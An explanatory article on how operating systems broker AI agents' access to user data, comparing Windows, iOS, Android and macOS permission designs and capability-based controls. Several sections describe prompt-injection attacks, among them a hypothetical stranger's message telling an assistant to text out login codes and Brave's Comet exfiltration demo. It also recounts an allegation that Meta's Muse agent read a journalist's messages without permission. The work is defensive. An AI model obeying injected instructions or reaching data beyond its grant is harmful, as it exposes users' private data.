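# Operating system brokers for AI agents: controlling what competing assistants can see and do on a device

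## What is an operating system broker for AI agents?

An operating system broker for AI agents is a layer of a phone's or computer's operating system that controls agents' access to the user's data and apps. Every request an agent makes for data or an action passes through the broker, which can grant, narrow or refuse the request, or withdraw a permission it gave earlier. A device may run agents from several companies, often in competition with an agent from the platform owner, the company that controls the operating system (such as Apple, Google or Microsoft). Who should run the broker in that situation is in dispute in the European Union, where Apple has proposed the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary for rival assistants, and the European Commission issued a decision on Android in July 2026.

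### Agents and the isolation of apps

An agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps on a user's behalf, such as reading messages or booking a taxi. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation that the program around the model can perform for it, such as a web search. The program combines the user's request, notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt, which it sends to the model. When the model replies with a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit on steps. The company that makes the agent, the agent provider, usually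 runs the model on its own servers, so tool results generally leave the device.

A broker has to govern both what an agent can observe, such as a screen image or the code of a web page, and what it can do, such as type, move between screens or call outside services. *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents that operate phones and computers, makes this distinction.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a friend's flight number in the user's messages and put the arrival in the calendar. The assistant has to search the messages, look up the flight on an airline's or tracking service's site, and write a calendar event. Even this small errand involves three apps or services, and larger ones need more. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that needs a reservation tool, the user's name and date of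 birth, and a credit card to book a flight.

Operating systems deliberately isolate apps from one another. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, each third-party app runs in a sandbox. It has its own directory for files, cannot open files stored by other apps, and can reach other information only through services that the system explicitly provides. The data Apple protects this way includes calendars, contacts, photos and reminders. Sandboxing also restricts what apps can do to each other. Under the rules in Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox*, sandboxed Mac apps cannot send commands to arbitrary other apps or change their preferences.

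Isolating apps from one another suits a game or a flashlight app, which doesn't need to read anyone's messages. It hinders an agent, which is useful largely because it can carry information from one app to another. A platform owner can exempt agents from the isolation, or keep the isolation and route agents' requests through a broker, the point where the system checks each request.

### The broker as a reference monitor

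The idea is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on securing computers shared by people with different security clearances, any of whom might write a program to seize files or the system itself. It proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. One can draw the list as a table, with a row for each party that makes requests, a column for each thing it might request, and the permitted uses in the cells. In a broker, the rows are agents and the columns are things like the message store, the calendar and the ability to send a text.

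Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, no program can bypass it, and it is small enough to test completely. Commercial systems of the time did not meet these conditions. Honeywell's GCOS III suspended its memory checks for most of the work it did on a program's behalf, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

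The conditions are still hard to meet. An assistant that can read the screen can bypass a broker that guards only the message store. A broker that uses a second language model to check whether a request looks sensible is hard to call small or fully testable. Instructions to the agent's own model, such as "never share login codes", are not a monitor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules written in a prompt satisfy none of Anderson's conditions, and Pirch and colleagues observe that later text can override such guidance because only the model itself applies it.

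Unlike a classical monitor, a broker also needs information about what a request is for. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) points out that a Linux or Windows kernel does not track whether a process exists to serve a customer's request, or whether it opened a network connection under delegated authority. For the flight errand, an ordinary permission system can hold the rule "this assistant may read messages", but it is harder to limit that access to finding one flight number.

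### One request, step by step

After reading the user's instruction, the assistant's model requests a search of the messages. The broker first establishes which agent is asking. Phones do something similar for apps. Apple controls access to user information partly through entitlements, which are statements attached to an app and digitally signed so that nobody can alter them afterwards. For agents, *AgentKernel* (2026) calls for an identity that records who built the agent, what code it runs and who authorised it. This is difficult when the model runs on a remote server, because a signature on the app reveals little about the code on the server.

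The broker then checks for a grant that covers the request. A grant's scope is the data, actions and recipients it allows, and how long it lasts. A broad grant might cover all messages indefinitely, while a narrow one might cover only this friend's messages from the past week and expire when the errand is over.

If the broker finds no grant, it can show the user a permission prompt, a dialog for allowing or denying the access. macOS already does this for whole classes of data. *TCC and the Platform Sandbox Policy* describes a background process, tccd, that prompts the user the first time an app requests access to a class of resource, such as contacts, and returns the stored answer from then on.

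Once permission is settled, the broker performs the action or passes it to the app that can. For a message search, it could give the assistant a copy of the message store, or run the search itself and return the two or three messages that match. The calendar entry is a separate request, which is easier to check if it arrives as a structured action, meaning a named operation with typed inputs such as a title, a date and a time. Finally, the broker logs which agent made the request, what it requested, which grant applied, and whether the request went through.

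After the search, the text of the matching messages is in the assistant's prompt, most likely on the provider's servers. The broker can inspect the assistant's next request but not how the model arrived at it. Information-flow control is meant to partly address this limitation by labeling data and restricting where it may go after an agent has read it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

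Suppose one of the messages is from a stranger, who mentions a flight so that a search will find the message and includes an instruction for any AI assistant to collect the user's recent login codes and text them to a certain number. Login codes are the short numbers that banks and websites send to confirm that the right person is signing in. The stranger needs only the user's phone number to send this message, and doesn't have to install any software on the phone.

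This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if they came from its user. The attacker's aim is exfiltration, the sending of private data to someone who should not have it. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, contrasts the attack with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly separate. A language model has no such separation, because it takes in one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection completely. The attack also looks normal at the operating system level. An injected instruction in a tool's reply is well-formed data,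 as *AgentKernel* notes, and breaks no rule about system calls.

*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Kaul Sahib, demonstrates a theft much like the one in the flight example. The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, to summarise the page. Comet found the user's email address on their Perplexity account page, requested a one-time login code, opened their Gmail to read it, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The user did nothing after asking for the summary. Both researchers work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw within two days of their report in July 2025.

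The Hacker News (2026) reported that Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach had also steered Google's Gemini assistant on Android through hostile phone notifications. Google has patched the flaw, and there is no evidence that anyone used it outside research. Criminals are at least trying the general method. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

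Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into using authority that person lacks. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. The compiler's code had been correct when the programmers wrote it. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart.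 His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it.

The hijacked assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger isn't allowed to read the user's login codes but the assistant is, and the broker receives a request from an agent the user has approved. Tymshare's programmers could go through the compiler and work out which authority each write should use, but nobody can do that inside a language model, where the user's request and the stranger's message are parts of the same text. For this reason, David C calls such models "inherently confusable" and recommends putting the limits outside them.

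### Three dangers and the controls against them

The flight errand can also go wrong without a stranger interfering. A provider may design its agent to request the whole message history to find one flight number, and then keep that history. An agent can also make a mistake, such as picking the friend's flight from last spring or pasting the entire conversation into a calendar invitation that other people can see. Wu and colleagues describe both excessive collection and accidental oversharing in the tools that agents rely on. A reservation tool might require passport numbers for domestic flights, or ask so vaguely for "relevant user data" that the model hands over more than the booking requires.

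Researchers tend to assume that some part of the agent's software can be trusted. Wu and colleagues treat the agent and the program around its model as trustworthy, though fallible, and focus on threats from outside tools. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as wholly untrusted but rely on the surrounding program to enforce the rules. A broker for competing agents cannot safely make either assumption, because the surrounding program belongs to the agent provider, and one concern is how much data that provider wants.

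A narrow scope helps against over-collection, hijacking and error. If the assistant may read only this friend's messages from the past week, the provider gets little data to keep, a hijacker finds no login codes, and a mistake does limited damage. The stranger's message never reaches the model. But an agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so nobody can specify the ideal permissions in advance.

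The effect of a permission prompt depends on what it asks and when. A user who wants an agent to find a flight number in their messages will agree to a dialog asking for access to them, so the dialog will stop neither a hijack nor an error. A prompt that shows the user a text to an unknown number just before it is sent is more likely to stop both, and Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend this kind of confirmation before an agent sends any email. A prompt helps against a provider that collects too much data only if the user can judge how much the task requires. Wu and colleagues argue that an agent may need so many pieces of data that constant questions would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

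Information-flow control is aimed at hijacking and error. It can keep login codes out of an outgoing text regardless of why the agent tried to include them. It does little to restrict a provider that already has the data on its servers, so that has to be done through contracts, law and audits. Training a model to disregard injected instructions makes a hijack less likely but doesn't affect what the provider chooses to collect. Logs can help with any of these dangers, but mostly afterwards. However, David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack. If so, a run of failed calls could expose one early.

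Any of these controls can be set so tightly that the agent becomes useless. David C quotes a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. This rule would stop the assistant from accessing the login codes after it had read the stranger's message. Taken literally, it would also stop the assistant from writing to the calendar, since a stranger has no right to do that either.

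Not every disclosure is a leak. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, imagines an assistant with permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who injects an instruction to send the calendar gets only what a genuine request would have produced, but one who injects an instruction to add a password reset code gets more. Dongol also points out that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure, so one has to check separately whether the agent completes its task. For the flight errand, this means checking both the calendar and what reached the stranger.

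## What do Windows, macOS, iOS and Android put between an agent and the user's data?

Each of these four operating systems has some parts of a broker, at different stages of readiness, but none sends every agent's requests through a single one. In a preview of Windows, agents have their own accounts and need consent to open personal folders. iOS and Android let apps offer structured actions, mainly to the assistant that comes with the phone. On the Mac, a permission called Full Disk Access exempts an app from most of the protection around the user's data. Apple is about to release a version of macOS that lets users grant only part of that access. It announced the change after a journalist alleged that an agent from Meta had read his messages without permission.

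### Windows: an account for each agent

Windows gives each person who shares a PC a separate account, and every file has access control settings that list the accounts that may open it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a design in which an agent also gets its own account, instead of working in the account of the person who gave it the task. Windows can then apply ordinary file rules to the agent and tell its actions apart from the user's. Microsoft's Copilot assistant has a feature called Copilot Actions, which clicks, types and scrolls through apps to complete a task. It runs in its own account in this way, according to Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025).

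The account comes with an agent workspace, a second Windows session with its own desktop that runs alongside the user's. The agent can use apps there while the user does other work, and it has only a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft considers this more efficient for common tasks than a full virtual machine, which would run a separate copy of Windows. The workspace isolates the agent less than a virtual machine would, because both sessions share one copy of Windows.

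Some of the preview's known faults show that Windows treats the agent as another user. A PC will not go to sleep while Copilot has an active conversation, and a user who tries to shut it down may see a warning that someone else is still using it.

On Windows 11, an agent's account starts with little access to the user's profile directory. The agent can request access to six folders there: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Permission covers both reading and writing. In the first preview builds, users could keep agents out of these folders only by turning off the whole feature, and TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access* reported fears that turning it on would give agents access by default. Microsoft then clarified that it would not. Builds from December 2025 show a consent dialog when an agent requests access to the folders. Users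 consent to each agent separately, and each has a settings page with three options: always allow, ask every time and never allow.

Users must give an agent access to all six folders or none, so they cannot let it into Documents while keeping it out of Pictures (Mills, 2026, *Windows 11 AI Consent Now Required for Agent File Access*). An agent that needs one booking confirmation from Downloads therefore also gets permission to read, change and delete family photos. This falls short of Microsoft's own principles, which call for authorisation to be "granular, specific and time bound". The option to always allow access also has no time limit. Microsoft says it will add finer controls before it makes the feature generally available.

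An agent's account needs no consent to open any folder that all signed-in users can open, such as the public profile, or to use any app installed for everyone on the PC. To keep an agent away from an app, the user has to install it only for particular accounts.

Microsoft's other principles describe a fairly complete broker. An agent should never have more rights than the user who started it. No other party on the system, including an administrator, should have special access to the agent, which would make it harder for other software to use the agent as a confused deputy. Users should be able to review a multi-step plan before the agent carries it out. Agents should produce logs, and Windows should be able to verify their actions with a tamper-evident audit log. These are design commitments, however, and the controls users have today are mostly the folder and connector settings.

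The whole system is experimental, and Mills described it in September 2026 as still part of experimental builds. It is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for every user of the PC. Microsoft warns that prompt injection could lead an agent to send out data or install malware.

The workspace also restricts only the agents that run in it. A conventional Windows program has the rights of whoever starts it, so an agent shipped as an ordinary desktop program can read the user's documents without triggering the six-folder dialog. The workspace therefore fails Anderson's condition that programs cannot bypass a reference monitor. Microsoft itself has a second route to the same files. Mills describes a file search in the Copilot app that can open documents and answer questions about them, and users turn it on or off in Copilot's own settings.

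### The Model Context Protocol and the Windows registry

Agents need to operate apps as well as read files. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. The maker of a service writes one program, called an MCP server, that any compatible agent can use, so each agent provider doesn't have to write its own connection to every service.

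When an agent's software connects to an MCP server, the server returns a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a definition of the inputs it accepts. The software adds the descriptions to the model's prompt and passes the model's calls to the server, which runs them and returns the results. For the flight errand, a calendar's server might offer a tool named "create event", and the model would fill in the friend's name and the arrival time.

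MCP turns requests into structured actions, which a broker can check, but it doesn't determine which agents on a PC should be able to reach which servers. Windows controls that access through the On-Device Registry, where developers register their MCP servers as "agent connectors" and agents find them. By default, registered connectors run inside the agent workspace, and the user must give permission before an agent can run one. Each agent's settings page lists its connectors next to its file permissions.

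Mills describes test connectors for File Explorer (the Windows file browser) and the Settings app. Because Windows controls connectors separately from folders, a user can let an agent change system settings while denying it access to their photos. This gives the user finer control than the six-folder grant, but they still have to approve a whole connector at once. If a mail connector offered both a search tool and a send tool, an agent given the connector to search mail could presumably send it too.

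### iOS: App Intents

iOS has no counterpart to macOS's Full Disk Access. A third-party assistant can ask for access to contacts or photos, but no permission lets it read the user's message store. iOS instead has App Intents, a framework Apple introduced in 2022 that lets apps offer structured actions to the system.

An app's developer declares each action in the app's code, with a title, typed inputs and the instructions that carry it out. A taxi app might declare "book a ride", with a pickup point and a destination. Siri, Spotlight search and the Shortcuts automation app can all find and run this action. When a user asks Siri for a taxi, Siri selects the action and fills in the inputs, and the app's own code makes the booking and returns the result. The developer can make the action stop for the user's confirmation, or require the user to unlock the phone first.

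This arrangement limits the data an assistant receives. The taxi app gives Siri the result of one booking, not access to its database. A messaging app could similarly offer a search action that returns only the message containing a flight number. But developers decide how much each action returns, and an action that returns a whole conversation is equally valid.

Parts of the operating system, such as Siri, run the actions that apps declare through App Intents. A rival assistant can declare its own actions for Siri to run, but it can't use the framework to run other apps' actions directly. Apple's proposed Trusted System Agent is meant to give rivals in the EU some of the access they lack. *Apple develops MCP integration for AI agents in iOS & macOS* (Milan, 2025) reported that test versions of iOS 26.1 contained groundwork for MCP, which could open another route for outside agents. This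 is weaker evidence than an announcement, and Apple's later proposal of the Trusted System Agent as a separate intermediary suggests that rivals still have no general access.

App Intents has been in public use for years, and Siri AI, the current version of Apple's assistant, is gaining more from it. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reports that in the iOS 27.3 beta, Siri can do more in and across Apple's apps, and developers can create actions for it to carry out. AppleInsider expected the final release later in December (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026).

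### Android: App Functions

Android's equivalent is App Functions, which Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* calls the mobile counterpart of MCP tools. MCP usually connects agents to tools on a server, while App Functions run on the phone. They need Android 16 or later.

Google's *AppFunctionManager* reference describes how a caller, such as an assistant, uses functions in Android apps. A developer lists an app's functions in a file that ships with the app. The caller searches for functions among the apps that Android lets it see and checks whether a function is enabled. It then sends a request, the app runs its own code, and the caller receives a result or an error. The caller can cancel a request in progress.

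An app can disable a function at any time, after which calls to it fail. From API level 37, the level after Android 16's, an app can also register a function only while a particular screen is open. A function for editing the current document could then become unavailable when the user closes the document. This ties the agent's access to what the user is doing, without another prompt.

Google warns that a function's description may change if the app updates between a caller's search and its call. A broker that approved a function based on its description would have to check again when the call arrived.

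An Android app can always run its own functions, but to discover or run another app's, it needs a permission named EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS or a second one reserved by name for the system. Google's overview lists agents, apps and assistants like Gemini as possible callers, though not all of them can necessarily get the permission. Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission* changed a comment in Android's source code to say that Android currently grants the permission only to privileged system apps, which come with the phone and have special rights. An assistant that a user downloads from a store would therefore not qualify. The previous wording had limited the permission to preinstalled apps that also held the role of the phone's assistant. The comment is undated, and Google may have relaxed the rule since. It also says that apps offering functions can choose to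 refuse callers that hold this permission.

The early design gave users little control, but version 37.2 of the interface lets them control access while apps are running. Android no longer automatically grants "always allow" access at installation to apps that declare support for this control when invoking functions. Other apps still get that access by default, although users can restrict or block it in the system settings. Google says that a future release will ignore the declaration, which suggests that the exception for older apps is temporary.

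App Functions are part of Android 16, but Google calls the wider effort early and beta-stage, 9to5Google reported. Developers who want Gemini to use their functions must apply to a preview programme, according to Google. Google is also developing Computer Control, which lets the agent work through an app's screen when the app offers no functions.

### Full Disk Access on the Mac

The Mac is more open than the iPhone. Users can download programs from anywhere and give them broad permissions, which has made the Mac attractive to agent providers. One such permission, Full Disk Access, lets an app skip most of the prompts that macOS normally shows for each class of sensitive data.

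The permission gives an app access to files, email, messages and browsing history, according to an Apple notice that Heer (2026) reproduces in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*. Apple says the permission exists so that backup apps can work properly, but people use it for much more. Heer has granted it to disk utilities, a design program and Terminal, the Mac's command-line app, to avoid a stream of permission requests.

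macOS 27.2 has a second broad permission, called Device Control and Data Access. An app with this permission can send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app, according to Apple's description, which Hackett (2026) quotes in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. Unlike Full Disk Access, which exposes stored data, this permission also lets an app act as the user.

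Neither permission suits a task like finding one flight number in the user's messages. On a Mac, the user would have to give the assistant access to all their messages, mail and browsing history for as long as the permission stayed on. Any narrower limit would have to come from the agent provider's own settings.

### The dispute over Meta's Muse

In articles from September and October 2026, the journalist Jason Aten of *Inc.* said that Muse, Meta's AI agent, had read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. The order of events is unclear from the articles, and Heer, who compared them with Meta's response, found the account confusing.

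Meta's Andy Stone replied that Muse can read messages only if the user has turned on a Muse setting called the Messages Connector. Muse also needs Full Disk Access, because macOS protects the messages database. Aten said he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages", but later found the connector enabled in Muse's settings. His follow-up article also implies that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages afterwards. Heer points out that this could indicate a security flaw in macOS.

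The developer Jeff Johnson then tried to reproduce the circumstances. He concluded that if Muse did upload the database, the only plausible explanation was that Aten had granted Full Disk Access at some point.

Johnson's conclusion is compatible with most of Aten's complaint. It concerns the permission that macOS controls, not who turned on the Messages Connector. That setting is in Meta's software, so a user who wants to know who turned it on has to rely on Meta's account or on memory. The reports also don't establish that macOS kept allowing access after Aten withdrew it. If Muse copied the messages while the permission was on, it could have kept answering questions from the copy, which would look to the user much like continued access.

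Whichever account is right, the case shows what is wrong with a broad grant of access. The agent provider ran the only check on the Mac that could separate messages from other data. If macOS had been able to give Muse access to some folders but not the message store, Apple's software would have enforced Aten's refusal, and he could have looked it up in System Settings.

### Apple's notice and the changes in macOS 27.3

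On 2 October, Apple told developers in a notice that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed everything on users' systems without the users fully understanding this. Apple added that access to a communication app also compromises the privacy of the people users communicate with, who have not agreed to it. It said future controls would require "very explicit user action" because the risks would grow as agents became more capable and autonomous. The notice named no company, though Heer thinks it was clearly a response to Aten. It also gave no details, and Heer worried that Apple might restrict the permission to backup apps alone.

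Apple kept Full Disk Access in the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, but changed how users grant it. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) gives the most thorough account. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user selects. The alternative, "Bypass System Protections", requires the user to approve each type of data separately with a red button, turn on Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm again. A red warning sign then stays next to the app in the settings.

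Apple also divided the Device Control and Data Access switch in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology such as screen readers, and System & App Protection Override is for apps that automate tasks or control other apps. Users can select which apps an app of the second kind may control, such as Mail but not Messages, an example Hackett quotes from Chance Miller of 9to5Mac. Users can also make an app request permission every time it needs access, and the menu bar shows a notice when one app is controlling another. Viticci (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* that the menu bar also lists the apps that have Full Disk Access.

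These changes limit the scope of a permission that was all-or-nothing, but they leave gaps. The new rules apply only to new requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*), so an agent that obtained Full Disk Access before the update keeps it until the user revokes it. Backup and assistive apps can apply for an entitlement that preserves the old behaviour for new installations, and apps that Apple already knows keep that behaviour for now without the entitlement.

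Tsai points out that there is no read-only option. As on Windows, a user who wants an agent to search a folder must also let it change or delete the contents. In the second beta, apps also could not tell macOS which folders they needed or find out which ones they had received. Developers could only show instructions and hope that users followed them. Tsai quotes another developer, Kevin Grant, who doubts that any app will properly handle every combination of folders a user might allow, or that users will understand the consequences of each.

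Tsai also questions how reliable the underlying system is. Some of his customers add an app to the Full Disk Access list and find that it doesn't appear there. A command can sometimes repair the permission database, but in bad cases the user has to disable one of the Mac's core protections or reinstall macOS. Tsai's test Mac had several copies of his app, which the settings listed separately but without distinguishing them, and removing one removed them all. Such faults can leave users unsure whether they have revoked an app's access.

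The third beta addressed part of this by adding Private Folders, a feature that lets an app request specific sensitive folders instead of the whole disk (Pandey, 2026, *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps*). The user no longer has to work out which folders to pick. The prompts also state how many emails or messages the app could read (Levytam, 2026, *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access*). For the flight errand, a prompt that mentions 40,000 messages would make it obvious that the app was asking for more than it needed, but the user still couldn't grant access to only one friend's messages from the past week.

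None of this had reached the general public by 7 December 2026. Apple gave developers a release candidate that day, which will become the public version if no further bugs turn up, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). Until the public release, Macs outside the beta programme have the older, undivided switches.

The design has been received better than the October notice was. Viticci had feared that Apple would abolish Full Disk Access, but now thinks the new controls could increase the use of outside agents, since people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can limit their agents to a few folders. Wider use depends on the companies letting their agents run with partial access. If an agent won't start without access to the whole disk, anyone who wants to use it would still have to grant that access, and would have to click through more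 warnings than before.

### The platform owner's own assistant

Viticci has some sympathy for the argument that the warnings are convenient for Apple. Siri AI has access comparable to Full Disk Access, but it doesn't go through the same permission steps or appear in the list of apps with Full Disk Access. Heer notes that on the current macOS, Siri can reach an app unless the user excludes that app, whereas an outside agent has no access until the user grants it. Heer doubts that Apple made the change to protect Siri, but expects it to further disadvantage competitors.

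Microsoft comes closer to treating its own agents and competitors' agents equally, because Copilot Actions runs under the agent account like any other agent in the workspace. On Android, Gemini needs the same kind of permission as other callers, but this does little to make treatment equal if only preinstalled apps can hold that permission.

| System and status | Unit of grant | Duration | Revocation | Logging | Same checks for the owner's assistant? |
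|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace (preview, off by default) | All six personal folders together; connectors separately; set for each agent | Always, or ask every time | Settings page for each agent, or turn the feature off | Microsoft's principles call for a tamper-evident audit log | Yes for Copilot Actions; the Copilot app's file search has its own setting |
| iOS App Intents (released; further Siri actions in beta) | One action that an app offers to the system | As long as the app offers it | The user turns off Siri's use of the app | App Privacy Report, if the user turns it on, lists apps' recent use of data permissions | No; Siri can run other apps' actions, and rival assistants can't do so directly |
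| Android App Functions (in Android 16 and later; Google calls the effort early-stage) | A caller's access to the functions that apps offer | "Always allow" by default unless an app has adopted user control | System settings; apps can also disable a function | *AppFunctionManager* describes no log for users | Partly; Gemini needs a calling permission, which may be limited to privileged system apps |
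| macOS 27.3 (release candidate) | Chosen folders, chosen apps, or everything | Indefinite, or ask every time | System Settings; older grants last until the user removes them | Menu bar notices of broad access and of control over other apps | No, according to Viticci |

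## How can an agent's access be made narrow and revocable?

A broker can narrow an agent's access by giving it a separate capability for each thing a task requires, and can revoke each capability individually. For the flight errand, the agent would be able to search one friend's recent messages, look up one flight and add one calendar event. With only these capabilities, it could not steal the login code even if the stranger's instructions reached it. Researchers have built several agent systems around capabilities or similar limits, and some report far fewer successful attacks with modest drawbacks. But revocation cannot retrieve data that an agent has already copied, and someone still has to decide what each task requires.

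### Capabilities, access lists and standing authority

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966 in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*, a paper on computers that run many people's programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a region of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as reading but not writing. A program refers to a capability by its position in the list and can't invent one, because only the system can write to the list.

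A reference monitor consults a table showing which agents may use which resources. An access list is one column of that table, stored with the resource, such as the list of every agent that may use the calendar. A capability list is one row, showing everything that one agent may use. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder compare an access list to a guard who checks names, and a capability to a ticket that admits its holder. Access lists make it easy to see who can use a resource and to remove someone, while capabilities make it easy to pass on a limited right but harder to find and cancel every copy.

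For agents, how a program requests access matters more than where the system stores the permission. Under an access list, a program usually names a resource in text, and the system checks whether the program's account may use it. The request can succeed under any permission the account already holds, because the program doesn't specify which one to use. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

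Two Unix commands for copying a file illustrate the difference. With `cp notes.txt copy.txt`, the copying program receives two names and opens the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < notes.txt > copy.txt`, the command shell opens both files and hands the program one reference for reading and one for writing. The program could then do its job without the right to open any other file, though ordinary Unix still lets it open any file the user can.

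Capabilities would have prevented the compiler at Tymshare from overwriting the billing file. To get debugging output, a user would have had to give the compiler a capability to write to the output file. The compiler would have used that capability for the debugging output and its own capability for the usage statistics. A user with no capability for the billing file could not have directed the debugging output there.

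Capabilities protect a language model less well, because an injected instruction can make it use any capability it holds. An agent that can both read login codes and send texts is dangerous even if each right is a proper capability. The main benefit of capabilities for agents is that a broker can make them very narrow. This makes it practical to apply what Saltzer and Schroeder called least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its job requires.

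### Narrowing, delegation and revocation

Suppose the broker holds a capability, M, that permits searching, reading and sending any of the user's messages. To narrow it for the flight errand, the broker creates a small object that holds M but offers fewer operations and no way to send messages. When the agent requests a search, the object restricts it to messages from the friend (call her Ana) that arrived in the past seven days, runs it with M and returns the matches. The agent gets a reference to the object but never to M.

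The agent can delegate by passing its reference to another program, such as a helper that finds flight numbers in text. It can wrap the reference first, so that the helper sees only messages containing the word "flight". The agent can't widen the access, because anything it builds can make only the requests that its own capability permits. If A(X) is the set of requests that capability X allows, and the agent holds N and the helper holds H, then A(H) ⊆ A(N) ⊆ A(M).

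Mark Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), lists the ways a program can get a capability in such a system. It can start with the capability, create the object itself, receive the capability from whoever created the program, or receive it from a program that has both the capability and a connection to the recipient. Two agents with no connection, direct or indirect, therefore can't pass capabilities to each other.

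Revocation requires one more object, a forwarder, which passes each request on to the capability behind it. The broker gives the agent the forwarder and keeps a switch for it. When the errand ends, a timer runs out or the user presses stop, the broker flips the switch and the forwarder discards its reference to the capability, so every later request through it fails. That includes the helper's requests, which also go through the forwarder, so the broker doesn't have to find all the copies. A second forwarder between the agent and the helper would let the broker cut off the helper alone.

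Because a model handles only text, the broker must represent each capability as text when an agent runs on a remote server. If that text is a secret string, anyone who obtains it can use the capability, and a hijacked agent could send it to an attacker. It is safer to keep each agent's list of capabilities on the device and give the agent only the number of an entry, as Dennis and Van Horn did. Another agent can't use that number to access the same entry, provided the broker knows which agent is making the request.

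### The powerbox

A broker that asks "May this assistant read your files?" is still asking for broad permission. A powerbox is a trusted part of the system that has broad access itself and lets the user pick what an app can use. When an app needs a file, the powerbox shows the user's files in a window that the app can't read or control. When the user picks one, the powerbox gives the app access to that file alone, without a separate permission prompt. The Open dialog on a Mac works this way for sandboxed apps.

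Having the user pick the exact item to share suits an agent less well than a word processor, because people use agents to avoid looking for things themselves. A user who has to find the message with the flight number has already done much of the task. It would help if the broker offered a coarser choice, such as a list of conversations where tapping Ana's name lets the agent search her recent messages.

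The user's spoken or typed request could also serve as the choice. The broker could work out the same grant from "find Ana's flight number in my messages" without showing a window. For this to be safe, the broker has to receive the request directly from the user, because a hijacked agent or a provider that wants more data could misreport it.

### The flight errand as a list of capabilities

The agent could do the errand with three capabilities. The limits below are examples, and the agent would need a longer search window if the friend had sent her flight number a month ago.

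| Capability | What the agent may submit | What it gets back | Who receives data | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search messages | Search words; the broker adds "from Ana" and "past seven days" | Date and text of up to three matches | The agent provider | Ten minutes |
| Look up a flight | Airline code, flight number and date | Airport and expected arrival time | One flight-tracking service, then the agent provider | Three uses or ten minutes |
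| Add an event | Title, place, start and end; no guests, links or attachments | Confirmation | The user's private calendar | One use |

The agent has no capability to read other people's messages, read the calendar, send a text or contact any other website.

To steal the login codes, the stranger needs the agent to read the hostile message, find the codes and text them out. The stranger can still deliver the message, because the broker doesn't control who may text the user, but the agent's search leaves it out because it isn't from Ana. The instructions might reach the model another way, for example if Ana forwards the message or someone plants them in the tracking service's data. The agent may then try to obey, but it can search only texts from Ana, so it will find no codes unless she has sent some, and it can't send texts.

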